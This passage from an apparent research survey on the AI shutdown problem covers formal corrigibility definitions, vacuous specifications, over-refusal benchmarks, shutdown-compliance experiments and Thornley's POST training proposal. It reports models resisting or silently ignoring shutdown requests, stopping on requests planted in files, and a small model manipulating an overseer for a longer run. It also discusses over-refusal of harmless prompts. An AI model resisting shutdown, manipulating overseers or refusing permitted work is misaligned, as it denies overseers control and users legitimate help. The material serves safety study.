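In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) compare their definition of safety with this one. Roughly, they count an agent as safe if it eventually reaches a shutdown state. Their definition doesn't require obedience or vigilance, and they acknowledge that an agent can meet it even if it resists shutdown for a while or improperly influences the decision, as long as it shuts down later. They also note that an agent that seeks its own shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful.

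The third test can be applied by comparing shutdown instructability with Carey and Everitt's shutdown alignment, which requires the agent to shut down whenever that would be better for the human, whether or not the human asks. Every shutdown instructable agent is also shutdown aligned. To show that the reverse is false, they describe a chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask. The manipulation leads unhappy users to ask it to carry on, so it shuts down, which is what they needed. The chatbot is therefore shutdown aligned, but it isn't shutdown instructable because it doesn't follow its users' instructions.

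The difference matters if people change their minds. If the users just wanted the chatbot to do as they said, it would do worse than if it shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it never does worse than shutdown under any change in the human's values and behaviour that leaves the human vigilant. Nayebi proves that the conditions on his own list are independent.

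Gunter and colleagues use a separating example to find a gap in a different claim, that agents safe in one environment stay safe in a very similar one. A tiny change to the environment can add a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. An agent that goes there is "playing dead", and their theorem about near-optimal agents needs an extra condition to exclude this behavior.

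The last test is easy to pass in the chatbot example. A chatbot that doesn't manipulate anyone and does what its users ask keeps talking to the happy half and stops for the others. It meets all three conditions and has an expected utility of 0.5. Shutdown instructability is therefore consistent in this setting and has a useful solution as well as a trivial one. In a setting where every way of stopping a system did damage on balance, no agent would be cautious, and the conditions would be inconsistent.

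Carey and Everitt's algorithm, which maximises performance subject to the three conditions, would choose the useful chatbot over the one that is always off. But two of the conditions, vigilance and caution, depend on the human's true utility function. As they point out, designers who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions.

### When nobody makes a request

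Carey and Everitt also define a weaker kind of obedience, which requires only that the agent never disobeys in practice. If the chatbot improves until every user enjoys talking to it and nobody asks it to stop, it is weakly obedient even if it would ignore a request to stop.

Computer scientists have long known about this problem from *model checking*, in which a program checks whether a formula holds across every possible run of a system. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi give the standard example in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*. The formula AG(request → AF grant) means that on every run, every request eventually leads to a grant. It holds in a system that grants every request, but also in one that never receives a request.

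According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant first formally defined this failure in 1994, for formulas of the form "whenever p, then q" in systems where p never happens. Beer and colleagues extended the idea to other temporal formulas and found an efficient way to detect vacuity. Kupferman and Vardi say a formula holds vacuously if some part of it makes no difference to the result.

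To check for this, we can replace "grant" with something impossible. If the formula still holds, the grants made no difference. In the chatbot's case, "whenever a user asks it to stop, it both stops and continues" is true for the same reason as "whenever a user asks it to stop, it stops", because no user ever asks. The method of Beer and colleagues also produces an *interesting witness*, which here would be a run where someone makes a request and gets a grant. Like a useful agent that passes, this run would show that the requirement can be met non-trivially.

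A vacuous pass is worth checking, but it doesn't always indicate a problem. "If the robot breaks the vase, it tells its owner" holds vacuously for a robot that never breaks anything, which is a good outcome. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* criticises the early definition partly because it leads to too many debatable cases of this kind. It also finds that irrelevant changes to the system, or a switch to a logic with more operators, can change whether a formula counts as vacuous.

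*Bounded Loops* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents whose work must pass a hand-written check, such as a test suite, before it counts as finished. The rule "every test must pass" is satisfied when there are no tests. Commercial model checkers routinely check for vacuity, but there is no comparable automatic check for the tests and commands that most people use with AI agents.

### Winning by breaking the assumptions

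A related problem appears when a computer designs the controller. In *reactive synthesis*, an engineer specifies what to assume about the environment and what the controller must guarantee. The computer then looks for a controller that provides those guarantees in every environment that meets the assumptions.

Suppose the vase robot works in two rooms. The engineer assumes that people will keep opening the door between them, and asks for a robot that keeps delivering vases to the other room. A robot that leans against the door satisfies this specification. Nobody can open the door, so the assumption is false and the specification doesn't require any deliveries. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) report that synthesis tools often produce strategies of this kind, which are formally correct but not what the designer intended.

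Engineers can test for this before building anything. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) applies such a test in software that designs controllers for real robots. The test removes all restrictions on the controller and replaces its goal with an impossible one. If the controller can still win from some situation that could arise, it can only do so by making the environment break an assumption. This is the same method as replacing "grant" with something impossible in a formula. The software can also report which assumptions are responsible.

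Majumdar and colleagues instead change what counts as a solution. Their algorithm accepts only strategies that always leave the environment able to do what the engineer assumed it would keep doing, and it has the same asymptotic complexity as the ordinary method. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes a guideline that engineers should assume only what the environment can achieve whatever the controller does. The assumption about the door violates this guideline.

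Carey and Everitt avoid the same problem by making the agent responsible for the human's vigilance. If their definition had only required the agent to be beneficial when the human is vigilant, an agent could have satisfied it by deceiving the human.

A controller can also respect every assumption and still fail to reach its goal. Conner and colleagues compared ways of writing specifications for a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated delivery robot and a quadcopter. One way of writing the rules for retrying failed actions sometimes produced a controller that met its specification but could enter a loop from which it could never reach the goal. Only one of the formulations they tested gave working controllers in all six comparisons. They now search each controller for such loops, and their software does not build any controller that has them.

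### Proofs that leave out the task

Language models now write programs along with proofs that a computer can check. The proof shows only that the program meets the specification, which the model has often written too. In *Re:Form* (2025), the verifier accepted a model's specification that required −1.111 to equal −1.111.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often a successful check has little to do with the task. They had Claude Opus 4.7 use an existing method to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In Dafny, a *postcondition* states what must be true of a program's result, and the researchers looked for postconditions that referred to a separately written specification.

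| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of these, with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Of these, with a postcondition tied to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Attempts that passed ordinary tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

Most of the programs worked, including nearly all of those for HumanEval, the easiest of the three. But the verifier had proved little more than that they were well formed and would terminate. The method's sample prompt contained no postconditions, which may be why the model seldom wrote any. Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing reference doesn't prove a specification vacuous. A postcondition can state the whole task without referring to anything else, and one that refers to the specification can still be empty.

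One example from software verification is a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0, a program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7, just as a trivial agent can meet a set of alignment requirements without being useful.

One program-verification system rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs on one set of problems failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 on another. Some failures may have had causes other than the specifications, such as errors in translation between programming languages. Its developers then checked the specifications of the 1,316 programs from the second set that had passed both the verifier and the tests. Only 535 passed these checks, which included whether the specification accepted right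 answers and rejected wrong ones.

Weak specifications can look sensible. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), one task required pairs of numbers with no common factor. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that only ruled out pairs in which both numbers are even, so it allows 3 and 6. For a different task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification so strict that it rejected correct solutions.

*P³* (2026) describes a check for specifications in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The check separates specifications that no program can satisfy from those that are trivial or irrelevant to the task. Each specification has to accept a reference program that is known to work. The researchers then change working programs and see whether the specification rejects the altered versions. A language model also reviews each specification for statements that are always true or don't depend on the program.

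*Intent Formalization* (2026) likewise scores a specification by the share of altered outputs it detects, but warns that the alterations need to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. Software engineers have an advantage over researchers who study off buttons because they can generate wrong programs automatically, while someone has to think of each trivial agent.

### A model that refuses everything

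Researchers can add a usefulness condition for trained models by reporting a second score. For example, agents in the gridworld experiments that Thorstad discusses get one score for Neutrality and another for Usefulness.

For chatbots, the simplest trivial agent refuses every request, so it scores perfectly on any test that contains only harmful requests. Commercial models don't refuse everything, but many refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

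Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 open-weight models, using four benchmarks and more than 7.1 million responses. Other language models judged whether each response was a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. Five of the models did as follows on OR-Bench, a benchmark designed to expose unnecessary refusals:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
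|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across the 21 models, how often a model refused harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated with how often it gave unsafe answers (−0.032). If safety required refusing more harmless prompts, the models that did so should have given fewer unsafe answers. Airavata did badly on both measures, but Qwen did well on both, so the two requirements are compatible. The numbers for unsafe answers are less certain, because the two judges Al Hasan and Biswas used often disagreed about them.

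A comparison between models also doesn't show what happens when developers make one model more cautious. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that one existing safety method made models refuse most harmful requests, but often made them refuse many more harmless requests than before.

That paper also combines the two refusal rates into a single number, the F1 score, to make methods easier to compare. The score is 2PR/(P + R), where R is the share of harmful requests the model refuses and P is the share of its refusals that are of harmful requests. With 500 requests of each kind, a useless model that refuses all 1,000 has R = 1 and P = 0.5, for a score of 0.67. A model that refuses half the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones has R = 0.5 and P = 1, which gives the same score even though it answers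 every harmless request and complies with 250 harmful ones.

### A model that stops for anyone

Shutdown tests need a second score for the same reason. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer maths problems after the shutdown warning, so a model that gave up at the first opportunity would never have been counted as resisting.

A resistance rate also doesn't explain why a model resists. Thorstad reports that Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 67% of the time when the instructions also told it to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task. The Google DeepMind researchers removed the resistance with clearer instructions, and they argue in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models had mostly been confused about which instruction came first. They don't claim that their wording would always work.

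In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) test shutdown in the middle of ordinary programming work. They cut off a recording of an agent at work partway through, insert a request to shut down and see what the model does next. The request might, for example, come from a manager or include a warning that the agent has nearly used up its budget. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature that shows whether the request comes from its authorised operator.

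The experiment covered seven models and 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three collections. Each model received six kinds of request at ten points in every task or session, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. Doubt about who sent the request can't explain all of these failures, because 60.8% of those in the developers' sessions came after the model had verified the signature.

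In the first two collections, most models that didn't comply kept working without saying so, so a monitor that counted only explicit refusals would have missed them. In response to one budget warning, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check, including some in which the request to stop was hidden in a file or a database result that the model read during its task. A model should ignore such a request, because anyone could have put it there. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were:

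| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

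Without the signature check, Gemini appears to be one of the most obedient models, but it also stopped for most of the hidden requests. Qwen appears the least obedient and ignored every hidden request. Each model received only 32 hidden requests, so small differences mean little. Fable 5 disobeyed 23% of genuine requests without the signature check and none with it. The check gave it a way to recognise genuine requests, so it could be suspicious of unsigned ones without disobeying real ones.

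The hidden requests would expose a model that obeys every request to stop, but not one that obeys only signed requests and is bad at its tasks. The tests block the commands a model tries to run, so they don't measure whether it could have finished the task. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 already score agents on whether they finish tasks, so developers could report those scores alongside the test results.

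In Carey and Everitt's terms, inserting a shutdown request is a practical version of do(H = 0). It tests obedience even if nobody would have asked the model to stop, but it can't test vigilance, because the request arrives whatever the model has done. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for shutdown would score as fully compliant. To catch such an agent, they suggest giving agents a chance to influence whether the request is sent, for instance by putting the shutdown mechanism where the agent can tamper with it.

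## Does giving up complete preferences restore a useful agent?

Thornley's three theorems leave designers little room as long as an agent's preferences are complete, so Thornley proposes training agents whose preferences are incomplete in one particular way. A trajectory's length is the number of steps an agent runs before it shuts down. An agent has *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST, if it

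- has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and
- has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

A POST agent has a reason to do its task well however long it runs, but no reason to care how long it runs. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. When a POST agent knows exactly what each option leads to, it in effect picks at random how long to run and then does as well as it can in that time.

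### Why an extra fact doesn't settle the matter

If the fact-finding agent is indifferent between a short life with 4 facts and a long life with 5, adding one fact to the short life gives the agent a reason to bring that life about.

An agent with a preferential gap prefers 5 facts to 4 in a short life, but it has no preference between either short life and the long one. People often have gaps like this. Someone torn between two careers is usually still torn after the pay in one rises by $100 a year.

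No utility function can represent the agent's preferences, because the function would have to give the long life the same score as each of the short lives, even though the agent prefers one short life to the other.

### From outcomes to the button

In the First Theorem, the agent prevents a button press because it prefers the 10 facts it expects without a press to the 4 it expects with one. The two outcomes are lives of different lengths, so a POST agent has no preference between them and the proof doesn't apply to it.

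Lacking a preference between being shut down and carrying on doesn't by itself make an agent safe, because it might choose at random and resist shutdown half the time. Thornley replies that outside simple test environments, agents never choose between options that guarantee how long they will run. Resisting might give a 99% chance of running for another step and allowing shutdown a 1% chance, but both lengths remain possible either way. Thornley argues that no competent agent would give any length a probability of zero. An agent that did could never revise that estimate, whatever evidence it saw, and might even accept a bet in which it would lose everything if it ran for that length and gain nothing otherwise.

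Thornley therefore extends POST to lotteries. The agent can have a preference between two lotteries only if exactly the same lengths are possible in both. Resisting and allowing shutdown usually meet this condition, so the agent may prefer one of them, and Thornley needs a further condition to determine which. Roughly, this condition is that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't sacrifice anything to make some of them more likely.

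He gives the example of an ice cream shop where a wheel decides which flavour you get. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the server to bias the wheel. He also expects training to teach agents not to make such bribes, since a robot with no preference between two identical coffees would waste its user's money by bribing the barista for the one on the right.

POST agents that meet this condition are *neutral*, meaning that they never pay a cost to shift probability from one length to another. Thornley illustrates this with a misaligned agent that cares only about paperclips:

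| | Shut down after one step | Shut down after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90%) | 3 paperclips (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options one length at a time. Resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip at either length, so it allows shutdown, even though nobody wanted it to have that goal.

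### Is this a mistake about probability?

The neutral agent seems to make the same mistake as Thorstad's tax dodger, who ignores how his choice affects the odds. Thornley discusses a similar case from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. You should pay if that makes a smashed windshield much less likely, even though you will wish you had kept the $10 whether or not the windshield is smashed.

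Thornley replies that you should pay because you prefer losing $10 to losing a windshield. The paperclip agent, by contrast, doesn't prefer 2 paperclips in a long life to 1 in a short life, so its choice is consistent with its preferences. Users might still want an agent with different preferences.

Neutrality has the same form as weak indifference in Audere's impossibility proof, with early shutdown in place of a Northland victory. A neutral agent must therefore sometimes turn down the better of two bets that have no effect on when it shuts down, unless its preferences are cyclic.

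### When resisting is free

Neutrality rules out resisting shutdown only when resisting has some downside for the agent. Thornley assumes that for every way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good for every length of time the agent might run, and better for one of them. This is plausible if resisting takes time or effort, and even a tiny downside is enough.

But the assumption can fail. A neutral agent, like an agent with utility indifference, would have a reason to dismantle its shutdown system if it could use the parts to do its task better however long it ran.

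### Rewarding variety

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, which first appeared in 2024, train agents to have these preferences by paying them less each time they repeat a length. An agent plays the same small gridworld many times, collecting coins. Each run ends after a set number of steps unless the agent goes to a button that delays the end. In the i-th run, a coin of value c earns

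λ<sup>N − (i − 1)/k</sup> × c/m.

N is the number of earlier runs of the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent always collects as much as it can. Its first run earns 1. Its second earns about 0.95 (0.9<sup>0.5</sup>) if it has the same length as the first, and about 1.05 (0.9<sup>−0.5</sup>) if it has the other length. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't tell the runs apart. If it always chooses the long run, it earns about 1.95 over the two runs. If it chooses each length with probability 1/2, it expects about 2.00. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward over two or more runs chooses lengths as randomly as possible and collects as many coins as possible at each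 length.

Dividing by m stops the agent from favouring long runs just because they offer more coins. Designers of real systems may not know m, but an estimate may be enough. In a test without this division, agents still chose fairly randomly between two run lengths when one offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth anything from 0.1 to 10.

The method requires an algorithm that can learn to act at random. Standard Q-learning passes Orseau and Armstrong's test of safe interruptibility, but it can't do this, so the method can't use it.

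### Two scores

The researchers score agents on both halves of POST. *Neutrality* measures how random the choice of length is:

Neutrality = −Σ<sub>l</sub> P(l) × log<sub>2</sub> P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two lengths, an agent that always chooses the same one scores 0, one that chooses it 80% of the time scores 0.72, and one that chooses each half the time scores 1.

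*Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run:

Usefulness = Σ<sub>l</sub> P(l) × E(coins | l) / (most coins possible at length l).

A robot that never moves scores 0 on both because it never presses the button and collects nothing, so high scores on both rule out this trivial agent.

A high Neutrality score doesn't guarantee that an agent is neutral in Thornley's sense. The score measures how an agent chooses between lengths that are each guaranteed, whereas neutrality concerns what the agent will give up to change the odds of each length. Thornley and colleagues expect the two to go together, because an agent that is content to choose between lengths at random has no reason to give anything up to make one of them more likely.

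### Results in gridworlds

In their main gridworld, a run lasted 4 steps, or 8 if the agent pressed the button. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with the new reward and ten with an ordinary reward for collecting coins, for 131,072 runs each. Each agent's policy was a simple table, with no neural network.

The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button and scored 0.20 for Neutrality and 0.94 for Usefulness. The others pressed it about half the time and scored 0.99 for Neutrality and 0.90 for Usefulness. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents, so the method needed little extra training.

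Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved to neural networks and tested them on gridworlds they hadn't seen in training. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C:

| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.769 | 0.742 |

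The new reward also improved Usefulness, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. Agents trained with it did worse than ordinary agents on the training gridworlds but better on new ones. The researchers suspect that acting at random kept these agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely. If so, other ways of adding randomness might bring the same benefit.

### Results with language models

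An updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also covers two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. In one prompt, the model is writing a policy memo. It can keep the default shutdown time and produce a memo rated 7 or 6, or ask for extra time and produce one rated 10 or 8. The models learned from the reward to choose the 7 and the 10 about equally often.

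The more important test used a kind of choice absent from the models' training. In one prompt, a model is drafting a mayor's speech. It has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, which would leave a speech rated 4, and a 40% chance of a later one, which would allow a 9. It can spend time changing the odds to 30% and 70%, but the speech would then be rated 3 or 8. This raises the expected rating from 6.0 to 6.5 but lowers the rating by 1 whether the shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral model would leave the odds alone.

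| Model | Neutrality | Average probability of changing the odds | Prompts where this was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.009 | 0.62 | 59.4% |
| Qwen, after | 0.998 | 0.30 | 0.6% |
| Llama, before training | 0.709 | 0.42 | 53.0% |
| Llama, after | 0.999 | 0.23 | 0.0% |

This supports Thornley's prediction that training on known lengths carries over to uncertain ones. But a fully neutral model would never give something up to change the odds of shutdown, and these models still assign that choice a probability of 0.23 to 0.30. If they sampled their answers from these probabilities, they would interfere with shutdown about a quarter of the time.

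In another test, changing the odds of shutdown would improve the work at every length. Qwen tended to change them, as a neutral agent should. Llama did so less readily, so it may have learned partly to leave shutdown alone, and not just to avoid accepting worse work to influence it.

In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to get a longer run. Training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%, which is still far too often for a safety measure. The prompts in all these experiments only describe work and shutdown. The researchers plan to test agents on real tasks, including those in Terminal-Bench.

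### Can someone exploit the gaps?

Incomplete preferences can seem to make an agent exploitable. Suppose an agent is due a short life with 5 facts. Someone offers to swap it for a long life with 5 facts, and the agent may accept because it has no preference between the two. They then offer to swap the long life for a short one with 4 facts, and the agent may accept again for the same reason. If it accepts both swaps, it ends up with one fact fewer than it started with and gains nothing in return.

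The agent can avoid this by remembering what it has turned down and refusing anything worse. For example, if it has turned down a short life with 5 facts, it won't accept one with 4. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with incomplete preferences follow strategies that are strictly worse than an available alternative. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) presents theorems against this claim.

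But the remedy can make the agent act as though it preferred the long life. After the first swap, it will always keep the long life with 5 facts when someone offers a short one with 4. Over many choices, its preferences might become complete in practice, which Petersen calls *trammelling*, and Thornley's theorems could then apply again. The forum post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* grew out of a discussion with Petersen, and in the comments Thornley was optimistic that designers could overcome the remaining problems.

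Thornley's argument about uncertainty also offers a partial answer. These swaps require the agent to be certain of the length each option leads to, and he argues that competent agents in the real world never face such choices. It is therefore even more important that they refuse to give anything up to change the odds of different lengths, which the language models have only partly learned to do.

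### Building agents that don't shut down

POST doesn't prevent an agent from building others that carry on after it shuts down. In the comments on the forum version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes that a POST agent would do this if it helped enough at each possible trajectory length, but gives two reasons for optimism. The first is that copies of the agent would also be neutral, and changing them without damaging their abilities would be hard. The second is that a neutral agent won't spend extra resources to hide what it is building if the only benefit is avoiding an early shutdown, so people would probably notice and intervene.

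The argument about hiding depends on how the agent plans for unlikely cases. Even if it expected people to shut it down as soon as they saw what it was building, it would still have to care about its results if they didn't. A reader of Thornley's 2024 forum post objected that designers who could make agents care about very unlikely cases would have a simpler solution. They could train an agent to do what people would have wanted in an unlikely world where humanity had agreed not to build AI before solving alignment.

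### What the agent gives up

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents worse at their work, because there are often good reasons to prefer a longer life. In his example, a gridworld has two coins, and a run lasts 2 steps, or 5 if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins, but an agent trained for Neutrality presses it only half the time.

If each coin is worth 1 and a short run leaves time for only one, the ordinary agent collects 2 and the other agent averages 1.5. Both score 1 for Usefulness, because each collects all it can in the time it has. If we add coins that can be reached only in a long run, so that a long run is worth 1,000, the ordinary agent collects 1,000 and the other averages 500.5. As Thorstad points out, the loss has no upper limit. With two equally likely run lengths, the other agent always averages at least half of what it could have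 collected, but with ten it might average only a tenth.

Thornley's theory limits how far this example applies. Outside the gridworld, a neutral agent behaves roughly like an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it can't affect how long it runs, rather than choosing at random how long to run. It loses nothing by behaving this way if that certainty is correct.

Even when giving up complete preferences can restore a useful agent, the loss may be unlimited. Suppose the paperclip agent could make 1,000 paperclips at the second step instead of 2. It would then average 101 paperclips if it allowed shutdown and 900 if it resisted. It would still allow shutdown, because resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip at each length.

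Operators who want the agent off will be glad that it forgoes those paperclips. But the agent is neutral about shutdown whether or not they want it off. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral cleaning robot won't spend a minute at its charger, because for any given running time, the detour means less cleaning. Its designer could make charging part of the task or have someone else charge it, but would have to anticipate the problem.

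Thorstad argues that whether this safety tax is justified depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown in the first place, and he thinks the case for expecting catastrophic resistance is incomplete. Thornley intends POST as a second line of defence in case an agent's goals turn out to be wrong. He expects it to be easier to train than good goals, because it is simple and developers can easily observe how long an agent runs. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that POST might prove just as hard to train as good goals, in which case it would add little protection.

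### Would users call it useful?

The Usefulness score measures only part of what users want. An agent that always chose the shortest run would get the maximum score if it collected every coin within reach. Cullen and colleagues concede that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They avoid that measure because an agent could score well on it only by preferring longer runs, which would violate POST. Thorstad reads this as a compromise on the requirement that agents pursue their goals competently.

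Cullen and colleagues point to Thornley's argument that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, and they plan to test it by measuring performance without adjusting for length. The two measures can differ. In the policy memo example, a model that submits the memo rated 7 half the time and the memo rated 10 the other half gets the maximum Usefulness score of 1, but its average rating is 8.5 when it could have been 10.

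## Does ranking safety strictly above the task leave room for the task?

Designers can also keep an agent's preferences complete and rank safety above the task, so that no amount of good work makes up for breaking a safety rule. Nayebi takes this approach in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. He calls it the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, a simple model of an assistant and its overseer.

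### Why an ordinary reward fails

Nayebi begins with a negative result. An agent maximises a single discounted sum of rewards, in an environment with three special features:

- an action OFF, after which the agent earns 0 forever
- an action REWIRE, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward
- catastrophic states that people consider bad but that give the agent a positive reward.

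He proves that no reward function can meet all five desiderata of Soares and colleagues across all such environments. Suppose genuine rewards are at most 1 per step and the discount rate is 0.9. Genuine rewards are then worth at most 10 in total. OFF is worth 0, so the agent avoids it whenever it expects to earn more than that by continuing. If REWIRE gives a reward of 2.1 per step, it is worth 21, so the agent tampers with its reward. The agent also causes a catastrophe if that is the only way to reach a valuable enough resource.

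The result depends heavily on its assumptions, which make tampering score higher than anything else. It doesn't rule out every agent that maximises a single number. Nayebi's own agent also maximises one, but one that rewards different behaviour.

### Five utilities and their weights

In the off-switch game, the assistant has some action in mind. It can act without asking, wait for the human's approval, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five utilities:

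| Utility | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference (α<sub>1</sub>) | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 313 |
| Switch access (α<sub>2</sub>) | minus any change in the probability that the off switch works | 203 |
| Truthfulness (α<sub>3</sub>) | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 202 |
| Low impact (α<sub>4</sub>) | minus the average change in a set of auxiliary goals, from 0 to 1 | 201 |
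| Task (α<sub>5</sub>) | between −B and B | 1 |

The low-impact score adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that can't see everything. One of its auxiliary goals can be to keep the assistant's values the same, which discourages tampering.

The weights must fall from top to bottom and leave large enough gaps:

- α<sub>1</sub> > α<sub>3</sub> + α<sub>4</sub>/2 + Bα<sub>5</sub>
- α<sub>3</sub> > α<sub>4</sub>/2 + Bα<sub>5</sub>
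- α<sub>4</sub> > 2Bα<sub>5</sub>/c, where c is the smallest impact penalty above zero.

The example weights satisfy these conditions if B is 10 and c is 0.1. An assistant that waits gets its lowest score, 313 − 202 − 201 − 10 = −100, if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and does its task as badly as possible. An assistant that acts alone gets its highest score, −313 + 202 + 10 = −101, if it is honest, has no impact and does its task perfectly. Waiting therefore always scores higher than acting alone.

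Theorem 1 extends this reasoning to the other utilities. Every optimal assistant waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact penalty at zero. Within those limits, it maximises the task utility. This relaxes the fifth desideratum, because an agent that maximised only U<sub>N</sub> would skip asking whenever asking slowed it down.

The assistant may have learned its utilities imperfectly, or plan imperfectly. If ε measures these errors, Theorem 2 limits the probability of acting alone, switching itself off, lying or having an impact to

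ε × (1/Δ<sub>1</sub> + 1/Δ<sub>2</sub> + 1/Δ<sub>3</sub>).

The three Δs are the margins by which waiting, honesty and low impact are sure to beat their alternatives. With the example weights, the margins are 1 for waiting, 183 for honesty and 0.1 for low impact, so an error of 0.001 allows failures about 1.1% of the time. Roughly doubling the safety weights can lower this to about 0.01% if the error stays the same. In the 2026 workshop version, Nayebi cautions that the framework isn't a ready-made solution for current language models.

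### What does the assistant do all day?

In the one-round game, the task utility has very little effect on the assistant's behavior. The assistant always waits, so the task utility affects only what it says, and only when several truthful messages have the minimum impact. If there is just one such message, as Nayebi notes in his proof, the task utility has no effect.

Over many rounds, the assistant can also choose what to propose. But the impact penalty compares what it expects after the human's reply with what it would expect if it had done nothing, so approved actions seem to count too. Suppose the vase robot's task utility is 10 if the vase reaches the table and −10 if it stays on the shelf, and moving the vase changes the auxiliary goals by 0.1. With the example weights, its two possible requests score:

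- to carry the vase: 313 + 202 − 20.1 + 10 = 504.9
- to do nothing: 313 + 202 − 10 = 505.

The robot therefore asks for permission to do nothing.

Nayebi suggests two ways to adjust the penalty when its smallest value is tiny. One rounds every penalty up to the next multiple of a fixed step, which preserves the ranking but penalizes small changes even more. The other ignores changes below a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.1, the robot could move the vase without penalty.

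Even then, the robot's usefulness depends on how quickly the human answers its requests. If the human takes 30 seconds to check each one, the robot can carry out at most 960 actions in an eight-hour day. If nobody is there to answer, it keeps waiting, because it would lose points by acting alone or by switching itself off.

### Corrigibility without benefit

An overseer who answers every request can still make the assistant harmful. Nayebi proves with two examples that corrigibility and benefit are independent:

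- An action is worth −2 to the human and shutdown is worth −1. The assistant waits and tells the truth, but the overseer approves everything. The assistant is corrigible, and the result is −2.
- An action is worth a little more than 0 and shutdown is worth 0. The assistant disables the switch and acts without asking. The result is positive, but the assistant isn't corrigible.

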